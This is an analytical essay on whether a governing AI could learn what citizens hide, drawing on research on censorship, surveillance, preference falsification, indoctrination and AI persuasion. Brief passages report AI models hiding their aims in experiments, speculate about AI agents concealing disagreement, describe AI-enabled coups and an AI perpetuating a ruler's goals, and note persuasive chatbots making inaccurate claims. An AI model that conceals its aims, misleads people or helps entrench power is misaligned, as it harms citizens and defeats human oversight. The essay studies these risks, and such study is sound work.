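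Suppose that censors let newspapers expose up to 50 corrupt towns a year. In a good year 30 towns are corrupt, and the newspapers report them all. In a bad year 400 are corrupt, but the newspapers report only 50 before the censors stop them. People in a corrupt town who read about 50 cases can't tell whether there are others. But the government doesn't learn about the other 350 from the newspapers either, so the reporting is least complete when the country is doing worst.

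Such reporting checks mayors and police chiefs rather than the people who decide what journalists may print. It also helps a ruler mainly because he lacks a better way to watch his officials. If he had one, he would have less reason to tolerate journalists.

### Soldiers and officials who refuse

A government can survive even when both it and the public know that most people oppose it, if its forces are willing to shoot. Many governments have fallen when their forces would not. The security forces in Leipzig held back in 1989, as did the army in Bangladesh in 2024.

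People who carry out orders can also notice mistakes. A police officer evicting a family sees the people affected, who may be only a figure in a report to a minister. If the officer refuses, the government loses some of its power, and her superiors learn that something may be wrong with the order.

Civil servants can dissent quietly, for example by delaying, leaking or failing to cooperate. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, describes their partial independence as a neglected source of democratic resilience. They can resist abuses of power because politicians have only an imperfect view of what civil servants want and do.

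The possibility of revolt is sometimes enough to make a government change its policies. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that the industrial revolution caused such upheaval that advanced economies built welfare states to stave off socialist revolution. On this account, discontented workers got pensions and unemployment insurance without a revolution because governments believed one was possible.

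Refusal to carry out orders is a crude check on a government because the dissent behind it can be wrong. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas defied a court order and used the National Guard to keep nine black students out of a school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower sent federal troops, who obeyed their orders and escorted the students in. If those soldiers had sided with the crowd outside and refused, they would have helped preserve an injustice.

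### Enforcement without people

If machines could do the work of soldiers and police, a government would no longer have to worry about whether people would obey its orders. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raises this possibility in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. In a passage quoted by Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Amodei argues that today's autocracies need humans to carry out their orders, that humans are often willing to be only so inhumane, and that autocracies using AI would not have that limit. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the essay includes the strengthening of authoritarian governments among the dangers of AI.

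According to The Decoder, Amodei's main concern about autonomous weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button". Suppose an order needs 100 people, each of whom has a 2% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If automated weapons reduce the number of people to five, the chance rises to about 90%. An army can usually carry on after a few refusals, and soldiers influence one another, so the real figures would differ. But with fewer people, there is less chance that someone will object and that others will follow.

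The Decoder also reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. Whatever Amodei's motives, others have reached the same conclusion. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that if robots and drones fully replaced soldiers, they could take orders from one person or a small group. It expects armed forces to be cautious about this but says competition could rush them. A powerful head of state might also insist that military AI systems put his commands above the law.

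Strikes could become less effective in the same way. If AI systems can run the power stations and tax offices, a government can wait for human strikers to give up. Carvalho extends this argument to the whole economy. Throughout history, elites have needed other people to work and fight for them. If AI and robots did both, elites would have less reason to pay for public education or to support people who had lost their jobs. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and says AI progress may slow before it happens.

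Nagawa argues that a leader could use AI, without any robots, to find the officials who delay or leak and punish them in large numbers. Governments are collecting more data about their own officials, and AI can combine records that used to sit in separate systems. This would work best against people who resist one at a time. It would be less useful if a whole ministry refused at once, but removing the boldest officials first would make that less likely. Nagawa wants new legal protections for civil servants, although a leader who ignores other laws may ignore these too.

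Even a well-meaning governing AI with no wish to escape moral limits would lose a check on its errors if it relied on AI systems that shared its values to carry out its decisions. A human officer carrying out an eviction might notice something the governing AI's measurements left out, but these systems would judge the eviction by the same standard the governing AI used when ordering it.

### Stable totalitarianism

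The most extreme version of this worry is stable totalitarianism, a totalitarian government that lasts thousands of years or forever. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice about global problems, attributes the fall of past totalitarian governments to outside enemies, internal resistance and changes after a leader's death. The Nazis, for example, ruled Germany for only 12 years.

AI might remove all three dangers for a ruler. It could provide weapons that no rival could match and surveillance that detected resistance early. After the ruler died, an AI that controlled the army and the police could keep pursuing his goals, using error-correction techniques to stop those goals from changing. This last case is the closest to a governing AI with mistaken values, because the AI could preserve a benevolent founder's mistakes for as long as it could preserve a tyrant's cruel policies.

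80,000 Hours roughly estimates the chance of stable totalitarianism over the next century at below 1%, but is very unsure of the figure. Its *Why Orwell would hate AI* puts the chance at much less than 1%. The economist Bryan Caplan has given a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. Spread evenly over ten centuries, Caplan's figure is about 0.5% a century, so the estimates are closer than they look. None of them estimates how likely a well-intentioned AI would be to make a lasting mistake, which could happen without anyone wanting totalitarian rule.

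### How much would automation change?

Human enforcers have often failed to set a limit. The Khmer Rouge relied on people to murder about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years, and Chinese soldiers fired on protesters in 1989. Amodei claims only that humans often have limits, and the history of 1989 supports that, but any comparison of automated and human enforcement should include Cambodia as well as Leipzig.

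Truex asked two scholars of Chinese censorship, Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, about his worry that China's government had found a technological way to prevent revolution. Roberts agreed that AI could make surveillance more efficient and reduce a government's reliance on human agents with their own motives. But she expected people to keep learning what the government watches for and changing their behaviour, and activists to use the same tools. Pan pointed out that social media had not brought the democracy people first expected from it. She thought nobody yet knew whether AI would favour governments or citizens.

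Their answers give good reason not to assume that surveillance will always succeed. They are less reassuring about enforcement, because people who evade the censors and fill a square still need the forces facing them to hold back. A better reply to Amodei is that automated forces would depend for some time on people to build, supply and repair them. Those people could refuse, though there would be fewer of them and they might never see the protesters.

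Some writers have speculated that AI agents carrying out orders might also hide their disagreement until enough other agents had revealed theirs. In experiments, researchers have seen individual AI models hide their aims, but they have not shown that groups of models behave this way.

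## Could a governing AI find out what people conceal?

In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), the historian Yuval Noah Harari described democracy and dictatorship as two systems for processing data. Democracy divides the work among many people and institutions, while the dictators of the last century tried to decide everything in one place, where nobody could handle all the information this required. In the late twentieth century, democracy usually did better. But AI can process enormous amounts of information centrally, so Harari argued that concentrating information might become the dictators' "decisive advantage".

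The political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace disagreed in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022). *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) summarises their argument that authoritarian governments struggle to get good data in the first place. An official whose promotion depends on the harvest has reason to inflate the figures, and a computer given inflated figures will produce inflated forecasts. Machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases, can also reinforce its own mistakes. If a program wrongly marks a district as disloyal, the police search the district more, find more offences and feed these back into the program. In a democracy, journalists and opposition politicians may expose the error, but a dictatorship has silenced most of the people who would. Farrell later called these arguments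 plausible but said they still needed evidence.

The argument about officials would be weaker under a governing AI. If AI systems measured the harvest themselves, no ambitious official could alter the figure on its way to the capital. Citizens would still have their own reasons to mislead the AI about what they think.

### The authoritarian data problem

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, looked for evidence that citizens' caution makes AI less useful to a repressive government. Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem. Repression makes people censor themselves, which removes the data an AI would need to recognise dissent. The paper is forthcoming in the American Journal of Political Science, according to Purdue.

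According to Farrell, the 2023 version of the study scored the political sensitivity of 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, using a model from a Chinese social media company, which let Yang approximate the methods of real censors. The AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, and lost more accuracy in political crises. The 2023 abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), describes crises as times when people reveal their true preferences.

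Suppose the users of a platform have learned never to mention a certain general. A model trained on their posts has millions of remarks about football and food prices to learn from, but almost none about him. Then the police arrest the general, and in one evening thousands of people write about him in words that were not in the training data. The model has no examples from which to learn which of these posts are dangerous.

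More data of the same kind barely helped in Yang's simulations. If people are avoiding the general's name, another 10 million of their posts won't mention it either. Accuracy improved significantly when Yang added posts on similar subjects by Chinese-language users of Twitter, an uncensored platform. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) points out that data from democracies can therefore help authoritarian governments repress people. Censored text from authoritarian countries can also affect the output of AI systems developed in democracies.

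Foreign posts are an imperfect substitute. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, notes that people on Weibo and WeChat use coded language that may not resemble anything on Twitter. People abroad also have different worries, so their complaints differ from what people in China would say freely.

One of Farrell's readers was reminded of an old joke in which communism conquers the world but the Soviets keep Finland capitalist so that they know what goods should cost. An AI that governed one repressive country could similarly learn what dissent looks like from other countries. If similar AI systems governed every country and people everywhere were cautious, the AI would have no such outside source. It would have to rely on text from before it took power, which would become less useful as new grievances appeared.

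Yang's study is good evidence about a narrower problem than reading private opinion, because its model judges posts that people have already written. When the model fails in a crisis, open dissent gets past the censors, which is bad for them but preserves the error signal.

Newer language models may also do better at this task. They are trained on books, news and online discussions from many countries, which include a great deal of dissent, so they may recognise an unfamiliar complaint. A government can undo this advantage by censoring its own models. The political scientist Jennifer Pan told Truex about using the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to help relatives plan a visit to the Great Wall. When the answer mentioned Mao Zedong, the whole conversation disappeared, including the ticket prices. Molly Roberts, interviewed with Pan, said that an AI that doesn't "do politics very well" might fail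 the government that uses it.

Even a model that recognised every kind of dissent could not tell from a post praising the government whether its writer was sincere.

### Finding organisers and counting the discontented

A detector that combined posts with other records could give each person a risk score, but someone would have to decide what score counts as suspicious. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. If the cut-off is low, the police pursue many innocent people, who may come to resent the government, but if it is high, the police miss real opponents.

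The problem is worst when the people the government wants are rare. Suppose 10,000 of a country's 10 million adults are organising opposition. A detector flags 95% of the organisers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else:

organisers flagged: 0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500

others flagged: 0.05 × 9,990,000 = 499,500

Fewer than 2% of the 509,000 people the detector flags are organisers. The police can question everyone it flags and spend most of their time on people who have done nothing, or ignore the alerts and waste the money spent on the system.

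Better AI could change the numbers that go into this arithmetic, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they write that no amount of processing power can change it. If the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 0.01%, the detector would wrongly flag only about 1,000 people, and about 90% of everyone it flagged would be organisers. A government could also check flagged people with a second detector. If its errors were independent of the first one's and equally common, about 27% of the people flagged by both would be organisers, and a third such detector would raise this to 87%. In practice the errors would probably overlap. A man flagged because he shares a flat with an organiser may also look suspicious in his phone records and on street cameras.

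Anastasopoulos and Lian's better argument is that people adapt. Once people learn that the police are watching for certain words or journeys, they use other words and leave their phones at home. By the time the detector has been retrained on new examples, people may have changed their habits again. Local officials can also distort the results by suppressing or inflating alerts, depending on whether their superiors want stability or vigilance.

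A well-meaning AI that wanted to correct its policies would not need to find organisers. It would need to know how many people were unhappy and what about, and a detector that is useless for making arrests can be quite good at that. Suppose 30% of the same 10 million adults are discontented, and the detector flags 95% of them and 5% of the others. It will flag 3.2 million people, or 32%. Anyone who knows the two error rates can correct the figure by subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the rates:

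(0.32 − 0.05) ÷ (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.30

The detector has wrongly classified half a million people, but the estimate for the country is exactly right.

This works only if the error rates are correct. To measure them, researchers must test the detector on people whose private views they already know. Those are mostly people who have spoken openly, such as exiles and known dissidents, and they may write very differently from someone who praises the government in public and complains only to her sister. If the detector catches 95% of the exiles but only half of the people at home who are hiding their discontent, the correction gives the wrong answer:

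| People who are discontented | Discontented people the detector catches | Everyone the detector flags | Estimate that assumes it catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 32% | 30% |
| 30% | 50% | 18.5% | 15% |
| 15% | 95% | 18.5% | 15% |

The AI cannot distinguish between the last two rows. If the share of people it flags falls from 32% to 18.5%, the government may have halved discontent, or people may have become more careful. If they became so careful that the discontented wrote like everyone else, the detector would flag 5% of both groups. The correction would then divide zero by zero, and collecting more posts would not help.

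A list experiment could help measure the detector's errors by providing a separate estimate of discontent. If the experiment put discontent at 30%, and the detector flagged 18.5% of the population with a known rate of wrongly flagging 5% of contented people, an analyst could work out that it was catching half of the discontented. But if the list experiment had a margin of error of ten points either way, the share caught could be anywhere from about 39% to 73%. The AI could run much larger surveys to narrow the range, though people who distrusted the AI might not trust its surveys either.

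### The White Paper protests

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is the end of China's "zero covid" policy in 2022. Under that policy, the Health Code system gave each person a green, yellow or red status, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel or even leave home. It sent some people into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. In Henan province, depositors who wanted to protest about their frozen savings found that their codes had turned red, reportedly because local officials had changed them to stop the depositors from travelling.

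In October 2022, banners attacking the "dictator" appeared on Sitong Bridge in Beijing. The next month, people in several cities protested against the Covid lockdowns, and some made political demands. Many held up blank sheets of paper. People understood the message, but the sheets contained no forbidden words for a censor or a computer to find. On 7 December, the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of Covid rules since the pandemic began. It also detained or pressured some protesters and suppressed discussion of the protests. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening and abrupt loosening "threshold whiplash", where the threshold is the system's cut-off for treating someone as a risk.

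The case is stronger evidence about the harm false alarms cause than about the limits of detecting people's opinions. The Health Code was designed to identify people who might spread a virus, so its mistakes don't show how well an AI could detect discontent. The protesters also objected to lockdowns, which confined people whether or not the system had classified them correctly.

Pan instead thinks people protested in 2022 because the lockdowns had disrupted daily life for much of the population. She would not necessarily expect a similar reaction if surveillance harmed only a small minority and most people noticed less street crime. She has also found that Chinese officials will accept many false positives to avoid missing a single threat. Roberts adds that more accurate surveillance might provoke less backlash and so become stronger. Better AI could therefore make the calibration dilemma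 easier for a government.

The protests worked as an error signal. The government changed course within two weeks, although economic and administrative strain also contributed. It may have known earlier that people were angry, as East Germany's leaders had, and acted only when the public protested.

### How governments use AI to watch dissent

Governments mostly use AI to find dissent that people have already expressed. According to TechCrunch, OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had caught several Chinese entities using language models to track anti-government posts and smear dissidents. The same article describes a leaked dataset for training a language model to censor. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, called it "clear evidence" that the Chinese government or its affiliates wanted to use such models to improve repression. The Chinese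 embassy in Washington said it opposed "groundless attacks".

*The party's AI* (2025), by the Australian think tank ASPI, describes the use of language models to monitor public opinion in minority languages. In *AI-tocracy* (2025), Cao, Li and Yue studied a commercial censorship system from a leading Chinese company. They found that its decisions differ from those of human censors, but it can profile users on a large scale.

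China also exports its systems. Leaked material that the research group InterSecLab analysed describes AI that looks for unusual patterns in internet traffic and flags users as suspicious. According to the Carnegie Endowment, human analysts then review the alerts, adjust the system's sensitivity and decide what to do. So people still decide how unusual traffic must be to raise an alert, at least in these systems.

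AI is better at recognising a known person than at discovering what a stranger thinks. Moscow's metro surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin after he protested alone in 2019, and in 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his right to privacy. After the 2022 protests, Iran installed AI street cameras to detect women not wearing the compulsory headscarf. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that many women continued to go without one.

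In January 2026 millions of Iranians protested in all 31 provinces, and the government survived by using extreme violence that may have killed more than thirty thousand people. Surveillance cameras had not prevented the protests. As Lian (2026) writes in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, "seeing is not enforcing", and the government still needed people who were willing to shoot.

Surveillance can still reduce unrest without revealing private opinion. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues compared unrest across China with local governments' contracts for facial-recognition AI. They found that unrest led governments to buy more of the technology, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, conclude more broadly that AI surveillance now amplifies authoritarian power. This doesn't contradict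 Yang, since a camera can deter someone from protesting without detecting why they wanted to. But such deterrence is bad for error correction, because the protest disappears while its cause may remain.

### What people give away without saying it

The best reason to think an AI could find hidden dissent is that people reveal more than they intend to. In a 2013 study, the psychologist Michal Kosinski and two colleagues predicted the personal traits of more than 58,000 volunteers from the pages they had "liked" on Facebook. Given one gay man and one heterosexual man, their model could tell which was which 88% of the time. It did almost as well with Democrats and Republicans. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked pages that were explicitly about being gay, so the model relied mostly on likes that had no obvious connection to sexuality.

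A governing AI would have far more evidence, perhaps including what people buy, how long they pause over a news story and whom they visit after a funeral. It could notice that people who say the same loyal things behave differently. A careful citizen may know not to criticise the government but not know which ordinary habits, such as buying a certain brand of tea, are more common among its critics.

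However, Kosinski and his colleagues knew the sexual orientation that users had stated on their profiles, so their model could learn which likes went with each orientation. An AI looking for hidden dissent would have no such information about people who had not yet revealed their dissent. If it learned from their public statements instead, it would learn to predict what they say in public.

Simulated survey respondents have the same limitation. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered survey questions as each person would. On the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, the model matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as participants matched their own answers two weeks later. A government could use such simulations to test how people might respond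 to a policy, but if a frightened person lies to pollsters, an accurate simulation will repeat the lie. An AI could ask the simulated person how they would vote in a secret ballot, but it would need a real secret ballot to check whether the answer was right.

People might also tell a chatbot what they think. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, volunteers talked about themselves to an animated interviewer. Some believed that a computer controlled it, and others that a person did. Those who believed it was a computer were less afraid to disclose things and showed more sadness. They had less reason to worry about what another person would think of them.

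Someone who asks a chatbot how to cope with a hateful boss may tell it things they would never tell a pollster. If a governing AI had access to such conversations, it could learn much more from them than from Weibo posts, because people would be describing their problems rather than performing for an audience. They might explain what was wrong with a clinic as well as how they felt about it.

But the people in Lucas's experiment opened up because they thought nobody who mattered was listening, and a governing AI would matter more than anyone. If people learned that the system they confided in also allocated flats and directed the police, they might become as careful with it as East Germans were with a suspected informer. The AI's information might then be excellent for the first few years and much worse once people understood how it was using what they said.

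### Would people be frank with an AI that never punished?

If fear of punishment is what keeps people quiet, an AI that never punished dissent should meet less concealment. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, provide a way to examine this. In their model, each person would like to express a certain level of dissent, δ, between 0 and 1, and chooses how much to express, a. The authority notices it with probability

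ν + (1 − ν)a

where ν is the level of surveillance. Stronger dissent is easier to notice, so even an authority with no surveillance will probably hear about a speech in the main square.

The authority punishes what it notices if it exceeds a tolerated level, τ. In one version of the model, the punishment is ψ(a − τ), where ψ is its severity, so harsher criticism brings a harsher penalty. A person's utility is

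β(1 − δ + a) − punishment

where β is boldness, or how much the person cares about speaking freely compared with avoiding punishment.

If the authority tolerates nothing and has no surveillance (τ and ν are both 0), it notices dissent with probability a and imposes a penalty of ψa, so the expected punishment is ψa². People do best by expressing β/(2ψ), unless they wanted to express less than that anyway. If boldness β and severity ψ are both 1, everyone who wants to go beyond 0.5 stops at 0.5, so a moderate critic at 0.6 sounds the same as someone at 1 who wants to replace the whole government. If the authority doubles the severity, everyone above 0.25 sounds the same. Repression in this version first hides how strongly the angriest people feel, and as it gets harsher, it also hides the differences among milder critics.

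If the authority tolerates everything, everyone expresses exactly what they want to. An AI that never punished anyone would then hear all the dissent without needing any special skill at reading people.

However, people in the model respond to what they believe about the authority, and they can be wrong. A woman who thinks the AI tolerates no dissent will censor herself even if it tolerates all of it. She has some reason to be suspicious, because rulers have invited criticism before and then punished it. In 1956–57 Mao Zedong encouraged people to criticise the Chinese government in the Hundred Flowers Campaign. When some of them demanded a share of power, he sent thousands of outspoken critics to penal camps and labour exile.

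Daymude and colleagues found a similar sequence in a simulation with 100,000 people. The authority started with a moderate policy, made small random changes and kept those that reduced the combined burden of dissent and punishing it. In one run, it became more tolerant until it allowed all dissent, because punishing so many people would have been too great a burden. Then it gradually lowered its tolerance and increased surveillance and penalties. People dissented a little less each time, until hardly any dissent remained. The authority had not planned this crackdown when it allowed dissent.

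The simulated authority treats expressed dissent as something to reduce, whereas a governing AI that wanted to find its mistakes might value it. Even the simulated authority almost never came to suppress dissent when people were bold enough and moderately discontented, because too many of them kept speaking despite the penalties. But people living under an AI could not easily tell which kind of authority they had. Ten years of tolerance might mean that it would never punish critics, or only that it had not yet found punishment worthwhile.

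Surveillance can also silence people even when penalties stay the same. In June 2013 the public learned how extensively the American National Security Agency was monitoring the internet. Traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects fell immediately, although the government had made no corresponding change to what it tolerated or how severely it punished people. An AI that read everything might frighten people in the same way, even if it promised not to punish anyone.

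A governing AI also could not promise how other people would react. A closeted gay man may be hiding from his parents, and a student who exaggerates her progressive views is probably more worried about her friends than about the state. Such people might be more willing to confide in the AI if it kept what it read secret, but they would have to believe that it would never expose them by accident, for example by sending the man a leaflet that his mother might open.

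An AI that responded generously to complaints would remove one reason to hide discontent but create a reason to fake it. If unhappy tenants got better flats, for example, contented tenants would have reason to sound unhappy. The AI could compare what people said with how they lived, but people who knew this might change their behaviour too.

People might begin to trust the AI's promise not to punish critics if they repeatedly saw critics embarrass it and keep their jobs and flats, especially when it could easily have silenced them. They would have even more reason to speak if it could not find out who had said what. Voters in a secret ballot don't have to rely on the officials' goodwill, because the officials can't tell who cast which ballot. An AI that reads private messages and tracks people's movements takes away that protection. The better it becomes at identifying what each person thinks,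 the more people depend on its goodwill and that of anyone who might later take control of it or its records.

### When only the government knows

As Farrell points out, authoritarian governments want to know what their citizens think, but they don't want the citizens to know what other citizens think. An AI good at reading opinion could replace these governments' secret polls, without any risk that a pollster would leak the results.

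Kuran's example of a ten-person society shows what a government could do with such information. One person openly opposed the government, and eight others eventually joined him after an official humiliated one of them. Suppose an AI had noticed her anger and arranged an immediate apology. She would again have needed to see 20% of the society in open opposition before joining, and open opposition would have stayed at 10%. The AI would have prevented the cascade without changing any of the policies that the other seven disliked.

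A well-meaning AI might change those policies too, once it knew that people objected to them. Reading opinion would then have corrected its mistakes sooner and with less suffering than a revolution. But if the AI still thought its policies were right, reading opinion would not give dissenters the common knowledge they needed to pressure it. The AI would know that nine of the ten were ready to oppose it under the right conditions, while eight of those nine kept waiting for someone else to speak.

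## Could a governing AI change what people privately think?

Kuran took private preferences as given in his 1989 model, but his 1993 paper *The Unthinkable and the Unthought* describes how ideas can disappear when people keep quiet about them. An idea is unthinkable when people who voice it seem immoral or uncivil, so those who hold it keep it to themselves. It becomes unthought when it no longer occurs to anyone, so nobody is hiding it anymore.

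This can happen within a generation because people can't investigate everything, so they take many of their beliefs from what others appear to believe, which psychologists call social proof. If all the parents in a village praise its school, a newcomer has good reason to think well of it, even if half of them are lying. It also happens between generations, because children rarely reopen questions that their parents treated as settled.

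Some dissenters also change their minds. In *Private Truths, Public Lies*, his New Republic review of Kuran's 1995 book, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains that it is distressing to believe something everyone else finds stupid or offensive. People can relieve the distress by giving up the belief.

The main example in Kuran (1987), *Preference Falsification, Policy Continuity and Collective Conservatism*, is caste in India, where birth assigned people to ranked occupational groups. The system lasted for many centuries with little use of force, and Kuran set out to explain why the lowest castes were among its most committed supporters. Each caste ostracised members who criticised the rules. Doubters could have left together and founded a settlement without castes, but nobody wanted to go first, and people who never voiced their doubts could not find one another. The doctrine of karma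 taught that a low rank resulted from conduct in an earlier life and that patient obedience would earn a higher one in the next, and many people at the bottom came to see their position as fair.

Other low-ranked Indians only pretended to accept caste. Ethnographers have heard some confess to close friends that they doubt karma. Open objection never vanished completely either, since poets and preachers attacked caste centuries before Indian reformers took up egalitarian ideas from Europe. Caste therefore shows that long silence can truly persuade some of the people who suffer most from an arrangement, but it is weaker evidence that an idea can die out across a whole society.

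Sunstein objects to treating private preferences as the true ones, because people form even their most private views from what family, neighbours and newspapers tell them. A man may have picked up a racist opinion from his parents and be ashamed of it, so the tolerant view he professes in public may be closer to what he thinks is right. If Sunstein is correct, an AI would not wrong people merely by influencing their opinions, since something always influences them. It would matter more whether people could still hear the case against their new opinion, and whether they would keep that opinion after hearing it.

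### Sour grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster gave the best-known account of how people come to accept what they have. In *Sour Grapes* (1983) he borrowed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, meaning that he stops wanting something because he can't have it, and he doesn't notice the change. Elster contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. It also differs from learning. Someone who has lived in both a city and a village and prefers the village knows something about both, and will probably still prefer it when a flat in the city becomes available, whereas the fox may want the grapes again once he can reach them.

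In a 1944 survey made famous by the economist Amartya Sen, health researchers near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health, a year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Widows were among the most deprived people there, so they can hardly have been that much healthier than the men. They may have expected less. If so, a list experiment would not have uncovered more complaints, because the widows were not hiding any.

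The sociologist Steven Lukes treated this kind of contentment as a possible effect of power. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he described three dimensions of power. A mine owner uses the first when he defeats the miners in an open dispute over wages, and the second when he keeps wages off the agenda, so that the miners have a grievance but never get to raise it. He uses the third when he influences what they want, so that they never feel a grievance. Hidden dissent can survive the first two but not the third, because private opinion then matches public opinion.

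The difficulty with Lukes's idea is that an observer can say of any contented people that they would object if they knew better. Lukes suggested looking at what people do when the power over them weakens, and he too used caste as an example. Low-caste Indians often took the chance to raise their status or to leave Hinduism. In 1956 hundreds of thousands of them followed the reformer B. R. Ambedkar into Buddhism, which suggests that their acceptance of caste had been shallower than it looked. This test works only if the power weakens at some point, which might never happen under an AI that governed without interruption.

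### East German rule and Chinese textbooks

Germany's division gave researchers an unusually good chance to measure how a government affects what people want. For up to 45 years, East Germans lived under a state that managed most of the economy and taught them that it should. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005) compared them with West Germans after reunification, using surveys about who should provide financial security for groups such as the old, the sick and the unemployed. In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely to say that this was mainly the state's job. The effect was strongest among older people, who had spent longer under communism.

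East Germans were also poorer and had more to gain from a generous state. According to NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* (2006), this explained about a third of the difference. The rest could have come from indoctrination or from getting used to a state that did a lot. The surveys can't separate the two.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln expected the difference to disappear within one or two generations, but it has narrowed more slowly. In 2017 East Germans were still about ten points more likely to want the state to provide for the sick. On average, individuals' views stopped converging after 2002, and most of the later narrowing came from younger people replacing older ones. Even people born after reunification were more likely to favour a strong state if their parents came from the East, wherever they now lived. Families kept passing down the preference after the government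 that had encouraged it was gone.

China's new politics textbooks allow a cleaner comparison, because the government introduced them in different provinces in different years between 2004 and 2010. Two students from the same province who started high school a year apart could therefore have studied different material. The government openly intended the new books to influence students' political beliefs. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University to find out whether the books had done so.

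Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. Their attitudes on these subjects differed from other students' by 10 to 20% of a standard deviation. Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, meaning the share of students who came to hold a view among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate was 8%. At that rate, if half of a class of 100 already agreed with the government on some question, four of the other 50 would come to agree after using the new book. The rate was above 20% for more than a quarter of the outcomes. But the books had no clear effect on national identity or political behaviour, and attitudes to protecting the environment, if anything, moved in the opposite direction to the one the government intended.

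Cantoni and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that the students had only learned which answers the government wanted. Many respondents rated officials poorly, and the effect was no larger among cautious students, who had more reason to give safe answers. The new books also did not raise trust in banks, charities or foreign investors, so they had not just made students more agreeable.

It is harder to tell how much of the change was indoctrination. The word "election" appeared twice in the old textbook and 120 times in the new one, and students who used the new one were more likely to know that China holds elections for village heads. A student who came to see China as more democratic may have learned a true fact, absorbed a slanted idea of democracy, or both.

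Peking University students are also unusual. VoxEU's *Curriculum and ideology* suggests that less critical people might be easier to persuade, but accepts that few other governments could carry out such a reform as effectively. People can also refuse to have their children taught this way. When Hong Kong's government tried to introduce a mainland-style curriculum in 2012, tens of thousands protested. They had noticed the change and had something to compare it with.

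### Why did so much dissent survive until 1989?

Kuran's distinction between hard and soft beliefs helps to explain why communist governments still had so many opponents after four decades of trying to change private opinion. Hard beliefs rest on what people have observed or worked out for themselves, and soft beliefs rest only on social proof. A woman in Leipzig who queued for an hour and found no meat had a hard belief that the shop had run out. Her belief that capitalism would leave her unemployed and homeless was probably soft, and teachers and newspapers could influence it much more easily.

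The dissidents' views fit this. Until the 1980s, most Eastern European dissidents remained committed to some form of socialism, and many ordinary people who despised the party blamed corrupt leaders rather than the system. Indoctrination had narrowed the alternatives they could imagine, even though it had not persuaded them that all was well. That would also explain how East Germans could overthrow the party and still want the kind of state it had taught them to want.

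Kuran argues that a society is more likely to forget the alternatives to the existing order if it is closed to outside influence and no dissenters keep criticising that order in public. East Germany had churches where critics could meet, and most of its people could watch West German television. But the political scientists Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller found in 2009 that East Germans who could receive Western channels had been more satisfied with the regime than those who couldn't, perhaps because the programmes made life less dull.

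A governing AI that ran the schools and chose the news would have more control over both conditions than the East German party did. It would have less control over what people find in the shops. But people might ask it to explain what they found, and its explanation can attach a soft belief to a hard one. For example, a tenant knows that she is lonely in her new flat, but someone else has to tell her whether the housing policy caused her loneliness and whether a different policy would have been better.

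### What one conversation can do

Researchers have measured how far AI systems change people's political views, mostly by paying adults to talk to a chatbot for a few minutes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on what makes a language model more persuasive, covering 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by as much as 51%, and instructions about how to argue by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual and using a bigger model mattered less.

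The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so some of the people who changed their minds may have been misled.

In a Nature study, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points. The research survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes experiments in three countries in which some of the effect of a short conversation with an AI lasted more than a month.

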